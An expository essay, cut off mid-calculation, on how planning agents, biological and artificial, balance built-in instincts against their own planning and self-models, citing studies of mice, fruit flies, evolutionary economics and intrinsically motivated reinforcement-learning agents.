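# Self-models and instincts in planning agents: when each is worth having

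## What planning, instinct and self-modelling mean

An agent is anything that senses its situation and acts toward a goal, such as an animal, a robot or a program that plays chess. Agents work out some of their behaviour when the need arises, while other behaviour is in place before they have any experience. Biologists, psychologists and computer scientists study how these two kinds of behaviour work together. Related research covers what an agent gains from holding information about itself as well as its surroundings. Researchers in these fields use the same terms differently, so a single example helps to define them.

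A mouse is eating seeds some way from its burrow when it hears a rustle in the grass. It can bolt at once, or it can stay and work out what made the noise, which might be wind, another mouse or a weasel. If it bolts and the rustle was only wind, it loses a meal needlessly, but if it stays, a weasel could catch it while it is still working out what it heard.

The mouse's behaviour follows a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each situation the agent can find itself in. Running when there is a rustle close by and the burrow is within reach is one part of such a policy. The policy doesn't specify how the agent arrives at the action. A stored table of responses and a long search through possible futures can implement the same policy, and someone who watched only the behaviour could not tell which one the agent was using.

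*Planning* means choosing an action by predicting the consequences of several options and comparing them. To do this, the mouse needs a *world model*, which is whatever the agent uses to predict what follows from its actions. The model might include little more than where the burrow is and how often a rustle is a weasel. Suppose that one rustle in fifty is a weasel, that a mouse that stays put for a weasel dies, that running always saves it, and that its life is worth a thousand meals. The mouse then loses the equivalent of twenty meals on average by staying and one by running, so a planning mouse runs. If only one rustle in five thousand were a weasel, it would lose an average of a fifth of a meal by staying, so it would keep eating.

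An *instinct* is a response or preference fixed before the agent's own experience, by evolution or by a designer, and not worked out again at each decision. A mouse with an instinct to bolt runs without calculating whether it should. It behaves identically to the planning mouse when the chance of a weasel is one in fifty, but it still runs at one in five thousand, when the planning mouse does not. The definition includes preferences because evolution can also fix what an animal seeks, as with hunger, without fixing how the animal gets it.

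A *habit* is a response the agent learned itself and now produces without planning. A mouse that has fled down the same path many times takes it again without comparing routes. Habits and instincts have different origins but can look alike in the moment. Charles Darwin thought animals sometimes inherit habits, and wrote that the resemblance between such a habit and an instinct "becomes so close as not to be distinguished".

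### What makes a response an instinct

Flight in mice is a realistic example of instinct. Laboratory mice that have never met an aerial predator still flee from a dark disc expanding overhead, and in tests with sound, mice in innate flight move to the side of the chamber farthest from the noise. *Catch me if you can*, a study of free-living mice, uses these findings to test whether innate flight explains how its mice dodged other mice coming into a chamber. Innate flight alone should have sent them as far as possible from the entrance, but they moved differently, so the researchers looked for a more flexible explanation.

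According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), scientists have never agreed on a definition of "instinctive" or "innate". In 1895 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan collected his contemporaries' views and found that some held instinct to be unconscious while others defined it by consciousness. Some also thought humans had the fewest instincts of any animal, while William James thought they had the most. The definition above depends on where the response came from and whether the agent works it out when it decides.

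The test of origin needs care, because every trait develops through genes and environment together. Early ethologists, who studied behaviour as an evolved trait, relied on deprivation experiments. They raised a songbird from the egg without letting it hear its own species, and called the song innate if the bird sang it anyway. Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 that this shows only that the bird didn't need the one thing withheld. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of ethology, later answered by asking where the information in a trait comes from. A person's palms grow calluses where work rubs them, whereas ostriches hatch with calluses already at the pressure points of their legs. In both cases the position of the calluses carries information about where pressure falls, but the ostrich inherited that information.

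Lorenz's version is the one worth keeping. A response is "fixed before the agent's own experience" if the information that makes it useful came from ancestors or a designer, even if the response needed a normal upbringing to develop. An animal can also inherit a rule for using experience. The water flea *Daphnia pulex* grows defensive armour if it detects chemical traces of predators while developing. It gets the information that predators are nearby from its surroundings, but it presumably inherits the disposition to respond by growing armour.

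"Innate" therefore refers to where a response came from, and "automatic" to how it runs. The social psychologist Luther Lee Bernard complained in 1921 that writers on instinct would show that an act was automatic and conclude that it was inherited. That doesn't follow, because habits are automatic but learned.

There is also good experimental evidence that untaught behaviour need not be a single fixed reflex. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Economic and social modulations of innate decision-making in mice exposed to visual threats*, let mice leave a nest one at a time to collect a reward at the far end of an arena. As the mouse approached the reward, a dark disc expanded overhead like a diving bird. Over 3,862 trials with 140 mice, the mice fled at once in 11.8% of trials, paused to assess and then fled in 43.2%, froze in 5.8% and did not respond in 39.2%. Once the mice had some experience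 of a faint disc, a better reward made them less defensive. With a high-contrast disc, a better reward made them quicker to flee, which the researchers attribute to greater vigilance. The percentages partly reflect learning, because the mice got used to the disc within about ten trials, but no one trained them to fear it.

A response can also weigh things up without planning. To describe their results, Li and colleagues used an equation for the evidence in favour of escape, *x*:

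d*x* = (−α*x* + β*s*(*t*) − *r*) d*t* + δ d*W*

Here *s*(*t*) is the size of the disc, β is the weight it gets, α is the rate at which old evidence decays, *r* is a term that works against escape, and δ d*W* is random noise. The simulated mouse flees when *x* crosses a threshold. The equation does not predict what would follow from running or staying, so this is not planning by the definition above, even if the results look sensible. Real mice may still plan their escapes, but the fit means that sensible trade-offs are poor evidence that they do.

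Escape behaviour ranges from nearly automatic to quite elaborate across species. Evans, Stempel and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*, place the crayfish's tail flip at the simple end, but even this varies with the animal's state, since hungry crayfish flip less often at a shape passing overhead. Other animals, at the elaborate end, use remembered refuges and escape routes. An animal that knows it cannot reach a refuge will mostly freeze instead of running. Vale, Evans and Branco (2017), in *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice*, studied this dependence on learned knowledge of the surroundings. The mouse inherits its alarm at certain sights and sounds and a small stock of defensive actions, but it learns where to run, so it is misleading to use "the escape instinct" for more than the inherited part.

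### Instinct in artificial agents

Two things can serve as instincts in an artificial agent, which has no biological ancestors. One is a rule that a designer writes in. For example, a cleaning robot may stop whenever its bumper touches something, whatever route its planner has computed. The other is a response left by earlier training. Training adjusts a neural network's numerical parameters until its outputs score well, and the resulting tendencies persist on new tasks, including those where they no longer help. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose planning module develops late in training and is sometimes overridden by these older reflexes.

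A trained response is learned, so whether it is really an instinct depends on whether training counts as part of the agent's life or part of its making. For a system that trains first and works afterwards, the natural place to draw the line is the start of work. Responses the agent already has by then are roughly like a mouse's inherited responses. Those it learns on the job and comes to repeat without planning are habits. For a system that never stops learning, the line blurs, and one can only say how old a response is and what conditions shaped it.

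### Self-models

A *self-model* is information that an agent holds about itself and uses to predict or to choose. A serial number stored in a robot's memory is information about the robot, but it is not a self-model if no part of the control system ever reads it. A self-model does not have to be a separate component. When the mouse predicts that it will reach the burrow before a weasel does, it uses information about the weasel, the ground and itself, and these may be mixed together.

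A *body model* predicts how the agent's body will move and what it will sense when the agent acts. The foraging mouse uses one if it predicts how long the dash to the burrow will take, and predicts a slower dash when it has a lame leg. Robotics researchers usually mean this kind of self-model. *On the origins of self-modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) defines self-modelling as the process by which an agent learns a predictive model of its own dynamics, which it can use to try out behaviours internally before risking them in the world.

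A *choice model* predicts what the agent itself will choose later. Suppose a mouse plans to eat one more seed and then leave. The plan is good only if the mouse will actually leave after that seed. If it will reason the same way after every seed, it will not leave after this one, and its real choice is between leaving now and staying until something goes wrong. Even a perfect body model would not reveal this problem. Whether any mouse predicts its own choices in this way is an empirical question.

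A *reliability model* predicts how often the agent's own plans or instincts turn out right. The mouse has one if it keeps some record that bolting at rustles in this patch has nearly always been a false alarm, and that record affects whether it bolts again. This is similar to ordinary knowledge of the world, since "my alarms here are usually false" and "weasels are rare here" can rest on the same experience. They differ when the fault lies in the agent. A mouse that is deaf in one ear may misjudge the direction of every rustle, and learning more about weasels won't correct that error.

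These kinds need separate names because evidence for one is not evidence for the others. If a robot walks better with a model of its legs, that is no reason to think it would choose better with a model of its future choices.

Planning, instinct and self-modelling do not require consciousness. The philosopher Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, explains the conscious self as the content of a special kind of self-model, and says explicitly that a self-model can be entirely unconscious. His example is a four-legged robot that Josh Bongard and colleagues built in 2006. It infers its own structure from how its sensor readings change as it moves, uses that model to walk, and learns to limp when it loses part of a leg. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that the learning advantage of self-models may have contributed to the origin of self-awareness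 in humans, but a robot's body model is a self-model whether or not this conjecture about evolution is true.

A self-model can also be wrong. Metzinger describes a patient who had lost an arm but still felt it, frozen in place. When a mirror made his remaining hand appear where the missing one would have been, he felt the phantom arm move. When he shut his eyes, it froze again.

Self-interest is different from self-modelling. The crayfish's tail flip protects the crayfish without needing a model of it. A robot with a self-model could accurately predict that a task will burn out its motors and still carry on, because its goal is to finish the task. A self-model supplies information, and what the agent does with it depends on its goals.

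### Having both

An agent can have both instincts and a self-model. A mouse, for example, can have an inherited urge to bolt, a body model that predicts how the dash will go, and a record of its false alarms. Some process must then determine whether instinct, habit or planning controls the next action. This process is called *arbitration*, and the self-model can be one of its inputs.

Psychologists have studied a similar problem. Many animals approach cues that predict reward and avoid cues that predict punishment, a tendency known as Pavlovian bias. This is often useful, but *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* describes cases in which animals keep approaching a reward cue even though approaching it makes the reward go away. Instrumental control, by contrast, learns which action brings reward in which situation. *Controllability governs the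 balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Dorfman and Gershman, 2019) proposes that the brain infers which of these two systems better predicts reward and gives it more control. The theory implies that Pavlovian bias should grow when actions make little difference to reward, because the extra flexibility of instrumental learning then has no benefit. The paper's experiments found a stronger approach bias when control was low.

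This kind of arbitrator holds information about how well the agent's own predictors perform, so it is a simple reliability model. The comparison with the mouse is imperfect because subjects in such experiments learn the values of the cues, and only their readiness to approach or avoid might be instinctive.

An agent can arbitrate without a reliability model, though. The model in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* shifts weight between Pavlovian and instrumental control using a direct estimate of how uncontrollable outcomes are, without comparing the two predictors. That estimate is more about the situation than the agent. An arbitration rule may even be an instinct itself, such as a fixed rule to stop planning when something looms overhead. So a self-model may let an agent find out when to trust an instinct, but switching between instinct and planning doesn't show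 that the agent has a self-model.

This leaves three questions. The first is when a planning agent should act on what evolution, a designer or earlier training built into it, and when it should act on its own calculation. Both can be wrong, and the agent may have little time to check either.

The good regulator theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. A *regulator* is the part of a system that acts to keep an outcome steady or good, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. The theorem is popularly taken to say that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. Even if that is right, it does not show that self-models are nearly always useful, because a thermostat could model the room without modelling itself.

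Self-modelling may come in degrees. A robot that heads for its charger when its battery runs low meets the definition above because it uses information about itself to choose. If it also tracks how long it usually takes to find the charger, it meets the definition more fully. A person who avoids the supermarket when hungry seems to do something richer still, but it is not obvious that these cases lie on a single scale.

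## Why evolution or training builds in behaviour instead of leaving it to the planner

An agent that already knew its surroundings and could think instantly would gain little from instincts. Real agents start out knowing very little, and learning takes time and involves mistakes, some of them fatal. Evolution tends to favour a built-in response when these drawbacks of learning outweigh the harm the response does in situations it doesn't fit.

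### The price of learning

Suppose two kinds of seed grow around a burrow, one nourishing and one worthless. A mouse with an inherited taste for one kind makes the right choice with probability *p*, the chance that its taste fits the place where it was born. A mouse with no inherited taste has to find out. It spends the first 20% of its life guessing, when it is right half the time, and the rest using what it has learned, when it is right 90% of the time. Over its whole life it averages

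0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82

so the instinct does better only if *p* is above 0.82.

That threshold depends a good deal on how long the learner spends guessing and how many options it has. If guessing takes only 5% of a life, the learner averages 0.88, and an instinct has to be very reliable to beat it. If guessing takes half a life, the learner averages 0.70, so a short-lived animal can do well with a fairly crude instinct. More options also lower the learner's average. With ten kinds of seed and one good one, a guess is right a tenth of the time, and a learner that guesses for half its life averages only 0.50.

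The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, so it understates the case for instinct when one kind of mistake is fatal. Suppose that one in fifty of the rustles in the grass from the earlier example is a weasel. A mouse that sat through ten rustles to find out how often they were weasels would have an 18% chance of dying before it finished. A mouse that bolted all ten times would lose about ten meals. The instinct is wrong 98% of the time here, but each mistake loses only about a meal, and the mouse can't learn how often rustles are weasels without risking death.

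### Change between generations and change within a life

In *Change, regularity, and value in the evolution of animal learning*, the behavioural ecologist David Stephens (1991) argued that we should distinguish change between generations from change within an animal's lifetime. Learning is most useful when the parents' environment is a poor guide to what will benefit their offspring, but the offspring's own experience is a good one. A changing environment therefore doesn't always favour learning over instinct, because what an animal learns today may no longer be true tomorrow.

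The seed example shows why. Let *w* be the probability that what the mouse learned about the two seeds still holds when it chooses. If the good seed has changed, the mouse is right only when it would otherwise have been wrong, so its average becomes

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × [0.9*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*)] = 0.18 + 0.64*w*

The learner's accuracy is 0.82 at *w* = 1, as before, 0.66 at *w* = 0.75, and 0.50 at *w* = 0.5, where the past gives no information about the present. An instinct that is right only 60% of the time would beat the learner at *w* = 0.5, even though the environment is changing as fast as it can.

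Aimee Dunlap and Stephens tested these ideas on fruit flies, which breed fast enough to evolve in a laboratory. In an experiment published in 2009, they varied, across separate populations, how reliably a fly's experience pointed to the better choice and how predictable the best choice was in the first place. Some patterns of change favoured learning and others selected against it, as the theory predicts.

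A 2014 experiment tested how evolution shapes what flies can learn. According to the review *Origins of Knowledge*, the experimenters paired an unpleasant taste with colour or with odour for dozens of generations, and the reliability of each pairing affected how well the flies evolved to learn it. Populations in which odour had been the reliable warning became better at learning from odour. The review connects this with older work on rats, which readily associate a taste with sickness, and sights and sounds with an electric shock, but have trouble associating a taste with a shock, or sights and sounds with sickness.

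These flies inherited a readiness to learn one thing more easily than another, just as *Daphnia* inherits a rule for when to grow armour. Evolution can therefore fix the part of a behaviour that stays the same and leave the rest to learning. The experimenters created the selection themselves, so the experiment shows that reliability can shape learning in this way, but not how often it has done so in the wild.

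### Behaviour that takes too long to learn

Fixed behaviour can also be best where the environment differs a lot between individuals and adapting to it would be valuable. Lange and Sprekeler (2020) showed this in *Learning Not to Learn* for an agent that makes *T* choices between two options. One option always pays 0, and the other pays an average of μ. This average is constant throughout an agent's life but varies between agents, following a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ*p*, so the uncertain option is usually worse. Single payoffs scatter around μ with standard deviation σ*l*, and the larger this is, the longer it takes to learn μ.

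The best strategy is to try the uncertain option *n* times and then settle on whichever option looks better. Its expected total payoff is

−*n* + (*T* − *n*) × E[μ if the agent's estimate of μ is above 0; otherwise 0]

Each trial costs 1 on average, and the agent has only the remaining *T* − *n* choices in which to earn that back. Its estimate combines the average payoff it has seen, *r̄*, with the starting expectation of −1:

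estimate = (−1/σ*p*² + *n* *r̄*/σ*l*²) / (1/σ*p*² + *n*/σ*l*²)

Suppose σ*p* is 1, which makes the uncertain option better for about 16% of agents. If σ*l* is also 1, ten trials are informative, and about 15% of agents switch to the uncertain option afterwards. If σ*l* is 10, an agent switches only if its average payoff over the ten trials is above 10, which happens in about one life in two thousand. The same 16% would still gain by switching, but ten trials can't show them this, and further trials leave less time to benefit. Unless life is very long, the best policy is to always take the safe option.

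Lange and Sprekeler then tested whether training would reach the same answer. They used meta-learning, in which a slow outer process, corresponding to evolution, adjusts a neural network's parameters over many simulated lives. Within each life, the network can adapt only through its memory of recent choices and payoffs. Where learning was worthwhile according to the mathematics, the trained networks explored and then settled on the better option. Otherwise, they always took the safe option, even in tests where the other one was better.

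The switch between learning and a fixed response was abrupt. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks on a task close to the boundary, where learning was still the better strategy, and varied only the random starting point. Some networks learned and others never explored. Training can therefore leave an agent with a fixed response that is good enough but not the best, because the first small changes towards a better strategy lower its performance.

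They found something similar in a maze that held a small reward in a fixed place and larger rewards in places that varied between lives. Networks trained for short lives went repeatedly to the small reward. Those trained for longer lives searched for the medium reward, and those trained for still longer lives searched for the largest. Networks performed worse the more their lifetime in testing differed from their lifetime in training. A network that had learned to go to the small reward kept doing so even when it had plenty of time to look for a larger one.

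### How learning can turn into instinct

Learning can also help evolution find an instinct it would otherwise have missed. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in the 1890s. Animals that can learn a useful behaviour survive long enough to breed, and selection then favours those that need to learn less of it. The effect doesn't require offspring to inherit what their parents learned.

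*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) describes a small simulation in which each creature had 20 connections and benefited only if all 20 were set correctly. Only one of about a million combinations was correct, and a creature with 19 correct settings did no better than a creature with none, so selection could not favour partial progress. Each connection had a gene that fixed it correctly, fixed it incorrectly or left it open. At the start, about half the genes left their connections open, a quarter fixed them correctly and a quarter fixed them incorrectly. Each of the 1,000 creatures could make up to 1,000 guesses at the settings of its open connections. Those that found the right combination early had up to 20 times as many offspring as those that never found it.

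Without learning, the population would try 1,000 combinations per generation and find the right one about once in a thousand generations. Mating would then usually break it up. With learning, some creature should find it about every other generation. A successful creature must have no incorrect genes, and it probably has more correct ones than average. Its offspring inherit many of those, so they have fewer connections to guess and find the combination sooner. In the simulation, correct genes spread quickly and incorrect ones disappeared, but many genes stayed open because a creature with only a few open connections learns them so fast that setting them genetically makes little difference.

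The simulation suits the effect unusually well because its creatures recognise the right answer as soon as they reach it, and that answer never changes. If it did change, a population that had fixed all 20 genes could recover only through new mutations, whereas one with open genes could still relearn the connections left open.

### What an instinct costs when the environment changes

Comparing averages understates this danger, because an instinct that everyone shares fails for everyone at once. Suppose an instinct fits the environment in 90% of generations, and its owners have full success when it fits and a tenth of that when it doesn't. Their average success is 0.91, which is better than the learners' 0.82. But growth compounds across generations, so long-run growth depends on the geometric mean. The geometric mean for the instinct's owners is 0.1 to the power 0.1, or about 0.79, so the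 learners, who manage 0.82 in every generation, eventually outnumber them.

*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) explains why evolution should produce more aversion to shared risks than to independent ones. Individuals who independently face a risk to their offspring do better in the long run than individuals who face the same risk together. This result disappears in a continuous-time model where birth and death rates don't vary with age, but it generally returns when those rates do vary with age.

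### Why a planner needs built-in preferences

Even a planner good enough to do without the built-in actions described so far would need some way to tell which consequences of its options are better. Animals want food, warmth and sex, and many like to explore. Evolution could in principle have given them a single goal instead, to leave as many descendants as possible, and let them work out the rest.

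Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, explains part of this with a model in which an individual repeatedly chooses between two options whose payoffs it doesn't know. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Robson shows that if these numbers follow the rate at which outcomes produce offspring, the individual needs only a simple rule of thumb, and no beliefs about probabilities, to adapt quickly to any payoffs it meets.

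Evolution can build in preferences and leave decisions to the individual because selection and the individual draw on different information. Robson and Robalino give the example of an animal that must divide its time between several foods and choose where to look for each. The effect of a mixture of foods on the number of offspring has stayed the same for many generations, so selection can build it in as preferences. Only the animal can find out where the food is this week, because that information is new. They compare this to a firm whose owner sets a manager's incentives and leaves the daily decisions to the manager, who knows more about them.

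An animal can't simply value offspring and learn which foods produce them, because no animal has enough offspring to learn from. In Robson and Robalino's example, option A gives two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B has these probabilities reversed. An individual that tries each once and then commits to whichever did better, tossing a coin after a tie, picks A only two times in three. Three trials of each would raise this to just 79%. A built-in preference for A is right every time, because it rests on the experience of a great many ancestors. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* adds that evolutionary success takes longer than a lifetime to determine, so an animal needs to learn from a signal that arrives sooner.

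Built-in values also save effort. In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, Robson (2001) notes that an animal choosing between pairs of foods from a set of 20 would need 190 rules to cover every pair, but only 20 values. He also compares utility to the scoring in Deep Blue, IBM's chess program. Deep Blue could search only a limited number of moves ahead, so it scored the position at the end of each line using the remaining pieces and their arrangement. An animal that plans a few steps ahead likewise has to judge the situation it would reach without tracing the effects all the way to grandchildren.

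Robson also proves a converse, that if any rule leads to the best possible choices for every distribution of payoffs, the individual must behave as though it had this utility function. The function need not exist anywhere in the animal's brain, since a collection of simple rules could produce the same choices. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, criticises Robson for ignoring distinctions from other evolutionary theories, and thinks that taking them seriously leads to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. The converse also covers only rules that succeed for every distribution. Animals meet a limited range of situations, and a few rough rules might be enough for those.

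### Preferences that correct for bad beliefs

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, reach a similar conclusion from a different weakness in the agent. Robson's individual has too little experience, whereas theirs misjudges the information it has. Their argument goes through these steps:

1. An agent can accept or reject an opportunity, such as food that is risky to reach. It survives to reproduce with probability *P* if it accepts and *Q* if it rejects. Evolution favours agents that accept exactly when *P* is greater than *Q*.
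2. The agent doesn't observe *P* and *Q*. It gets a noisy signal about each.
3. It turns both signals into estimates by the same rule, even if one signal is much more reliable than the other. Let δ be its estimate of *P* − *Q*.
4. Evolution can't correct the rule separately for every situation, but it can attach a value *y* to the act of accepting, such as the pleasure of eating. If success is worth 1, the agent accepts when *y* + δ is above 0.
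5. The best *y* therefore makes the agent indifferent exactly when the true difference, given what it believes, averages zero. In symbols, E[*P* − *Q* | δ = −*y*] = 0.

So *y* should be zero only if the agent's estimates are right on average when it thinks the two options are equally good. Otherwise, the agent does better with a built-in liking for the act of eating if it tends to underrate eating when undecided, or a built-in dislike if it tends to overrate it.

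The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Samuelson and Swinkels defend by comparing how hard different traits are to evolve. Mutation can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, and selection will keep the change if it helps, however complicated the reason. It would be far harder to evolve a brain that is born knowing what vitamin A is and how it affects health. Likewise, mutation can strengthen sexual desire much more easily than it can produce an animal that knows a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time.

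One of their examples illustrates the size of the benefit. *Q* is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is pure noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1. *P* is also spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent sees it exactly. An agent that cares only about success then succeeds 50% of the time, which is no better than accepting every opportunity. The best *y* is 1/3, which raises the success rate to 52.5%. An agent that knew *Q* would succeed 55.6% of the time, so the preference recovers a little under half of the loss caused by bad information.

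The worse the agent's information, the stronger the preference should be. Suppose the true difference averages *a* + *b*δ, where a small *b* means that the agent's beliefs carry little information. The best *y* is then *a*/*b*. If *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.5, *y* is 0.2, and a strong enough belief can still override the preference. If *b* is 0.1 instead, *y* is 1, and because δ can't fall below −1, the agent accepts practically whatever it believes. The preference then works like a fixed response. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking, which people can hold off for only a few seconds and rarely have a good reason to resist.

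They use the same reasoning to explain temptation. A steak on the table and a steak at the end of a hunting trip have the same food value, but a hunter may know a lot about the dangers of this trip and very little about when the next famine will come. Evolution should therefore give the hunter's beliefs more influence over whether to hunt than over whether to eat. One way is to make it unpleasant to leave food in plain view uneaten. People who put the cashews away before dinner are coping with this kind of preference. On this account, the conflict they feel is useful in itself, and would have been useful in the ancestral environment too.

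### Artificial agents with a built-in reward

Experiments with artificial agents can test this directly, since the researchers know both the true objective and the agent's limitations. A reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximise a numerical reward, which usually matches the designer's objective. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues asked whether an agent given a different reward would do better on that objective.

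The researchers put an agent in a small grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent could see a worm only when they were on the same square. It learned a world model and used it to plan as far ahead as was useful, but the model didn't take into account where the agent had already looked. The researchers counted how many worms the agent ate in 10,000 steps.

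When rewarded only for eating, the agent ate 1.1 worms on average. Its model kept predicting food in places where it had eaten before, and the agent got stuck. An agent that moved at random ate 60.5. The researchers then searched for the best combination of a reward for eating and a reward for doing something the agent hadn't recently done in the same place. The best combination put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on novelty, and the agent ate 408.7 worms. It had the same faulty model, but the novelty reward kept it searching.

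Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran the same task for 200,000 steps and added an agent that remembered where it had looked. It ate 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.075 for the agent with the faulty model and a built-in preference for novelty. That preference made up for much, but not all, of the missing knowledge.

Sorg and colleagues also varied how far ahead the agent could plan, in a version where it could always see the worm. Rewarding novelty made no difference to an agent that couldn't plan at all, because it moved at random whatever its reward. It also made no difference when the agent could plan eight or more steps ahead, because the worm was never more than eight steps away. Between those extremes it helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning would have.

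In another of their environments, the shortest route to the worm led through a dark room where the agent couldn't tell two positions apart. An agent rewarded only for eating kept going in and coming out on the same side, and ate 0.014 worms per step. The researchers then added a penalty for places where the agent's predictions had recently been wrong and a small reward for trying new actions. The agent took the long way round and ate 0.090 worms per step, almost as many as the best agent that avoided the room. The penalty depends on a running record of the agent's own errors, so this agent had a simple reliability model as well as a built-in preference. The reward also transferred well to a second environment, where a fan blew the agent back.

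A built-in preference can be too strong. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, agents found food in boxes, and the best rewards made opening a box attractive in itself. Some agents learned to handle the boxes during the first half of their lives, when the boxes contained no food, and were ready when food appeared. Other rewards led agents to keep the boxes open even more of the time, but those agents neglected to eat.

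Finding a good reward can also take a lot of work. The box experiment required simulating 54,000 reward functions, and *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* notes that such exhaustive search does not scale. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that improves the reward while the agent is running. A preference that keeps changing with the agent's experience is no longer an instinct in the sense used here, although the rule for changing it may be.

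### If the agent knew as much as selection had "learned"

These results suggest that very capable planners gain little from built-in drives. In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, an agent that fully understands how the world works does strictly better if it values only descendants, because any separate taste for food will sometimes lead it to eat when it shouldn't. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's objective, and their planning experiment fits this.

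However, the condition is very hard to meet, because the agent would have to know what can be learned from its ancestors' successes and failures about food, danger and mates, and how far to trust each of its sources of information. Planning well is not enough. The agent that ate one worm in 10,000 steps had no limit on its planning, but it did far worse than chance because its model was wrong.

Some of the missing knowledge would also be dangerous to collect. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that evolution is likely to make people especially afraid of things they can't safely investigate themselves. But an agent could safely learn what an instinct encodes from records of what happened to others, as people do when they read about poisonous mushrooms. The instinct would then lose much of its advantage for that danger.

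The argument for built-in behaviour ranks the agents that evolution or a designer might have built by how many descendants they leave or how many worms they eat, so it gives an agent no reason to give up its own preferences. A person who learns that a love of sweet food evolved because sugar was once scarce has a good reason to doubt that sweet food is healthy, but no reason to start caring about their number of descendants instead. The discovery bears on the beliefs that an instinct stands in for, such as "this is good for you" or "that is dangerous", which are the parts of an instinct that a planner can check.

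## When a planner should trust its instincts

A planner can check the beliefs behind an instinct only if it plans well, and no agent starts out planning well. *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes how control might pass from instincts to planning. Alexander suggests that the planning module forms from some of the reflexes the agent first learned in training, and sits on top of the rest. At first the module is worse than the reflexes at most things, so the agent's policy for choosing between them heavily favours the reflexes. As the module improves, further training should shift control towards it. Alexander thinks the shift may be incomplete in real AIs, which could then show weakness of will as people do. He offers this account as his best guess about human willpower and says he doesn't know how true it is.

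The blogger Elias Schmied argues that human long-term planning is a collection of separate behaviours that people learn from each other, and he rejects the idea that planning grows out of reflexes. One reader objected, citing his own recent plan to move to Britain. He had worked out which visa suited him, researched earlier applications to estimate his chances, and timed his graduation to fit. Schmied replied that the reader had at first just heard "I need a visa" somewhere, and that it stuck for a social reason, such as wanting to be a person who knows how to get things done.

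Another reader pointed out that someone locked in a room with a pack of cards and the rules of solitaire would get better at the game without help. Schmied agreed, because solitaire gives quick feedback, but said that anything else is intractable to learn alone. A third reader suggested that reasoning might first succeed on short plans, so that the brain comes to rely on it for longer ones. Schmied asked what this "reasoning" consists of, and how the plan came to exist before success could reinforce it.

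His objection is strongest for plans that take years, because nobody gets enough attempts to learn them by trial and error. It is weaker for something like chess. A player may learn from others to look several moves ahead, but then finds out by playing which ways of looking ahead work. Both accounts rely heavily on introspection, and Schmied himself calls such abstract frames "usually not strictly falsifiable".

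The disagreement affects when to trust a plan. If Alexander is right that there is a single planning module, its overall record is a fair guide to its next plan. If Schmied is right, someone who plans journeys well may plan a career badly, and needs a separate record for each kind of plan.

### Instinct as evidence

A planner can treat an instinct as evidence about the conditions in which evolution or training produced it, instead of just obeying or ignoring it. The planner may know little about those conditions.

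Suppose an animal finds an unfamiliar berry and estimates a 10% chance that it is poisonous. It takes a tiny taste and feels disgust. Where its ancestors lived, 80% of poisonous foods and 20% of harmless ones caused disgust, so disgust is four times as likely if the berry is poisonous. The odds of poison rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or a probability of about 31%. But if the animal lives near farms that grow many harmless bitter vegetables, and 60% of harmless foods there cause disgust, the same feeling raises the probability to only 13%.

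To weigh the disgust properly, the animal has to know what triggers it, how often it was right and wrong under the old conditions, and whether those conditions still hold. The animal also has to know whether its own estimate already used the same evidence. If its 10% estimate already accounts for the bitter taste, the disgust adds little, because the disgust is a response to that taste.

An instinct also reflects how bad each kind of mistake was. The mouse in the earlier example values its life at a thousand meals and loses one meal by running, so running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a weasel is above one in a thousand. The urge to bolt is therefore evidence that the chance was usually above one in a thousand for its ancestors, not that a weasel is likely. A planner will overestimate the danger if it takes strong fear to mean a high probability, and it may be killed if it ignores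 the fear because weasels are rare.

A mouse would need a lot of experience to overrule this instinct safely. If exactly one rustle in a thousand is a weasel, there is about a 50% chance that 700 rustles in a row will be harmless, and about a 5% chance that 3,000 will be. So 700 harmless rustles are only weak evidence that the mouse should stop running. Looking at other mice could mislead it too. A mouse that always stays put dies at the first weasel, so the surviving mice that always stay put have never met one, however dangerous the field is.

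A planner that knows why the danger exists can skip much of this counting. A person who learns there are no weasels on an island can ignore the rustles from the first day.

### What a reliability model is worth

An agent may not know what conditions shaped its instincts, but it can still learn when its plans tend to fail. Suppose its instinct succeeds 70% of the time, while its plans succeed 90% of the time in familiar cases and 40% in unfamiliar ones. If the two kinds of case are equally common, its plans succeed 65% of the time overall, so an agent that can't tell them apart should always follow instinct.

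A perfect reliability model would tell it which cases are familiar enough for its plans to work. It would then plan in those and follow instinct in the rest, for a success rate of

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80

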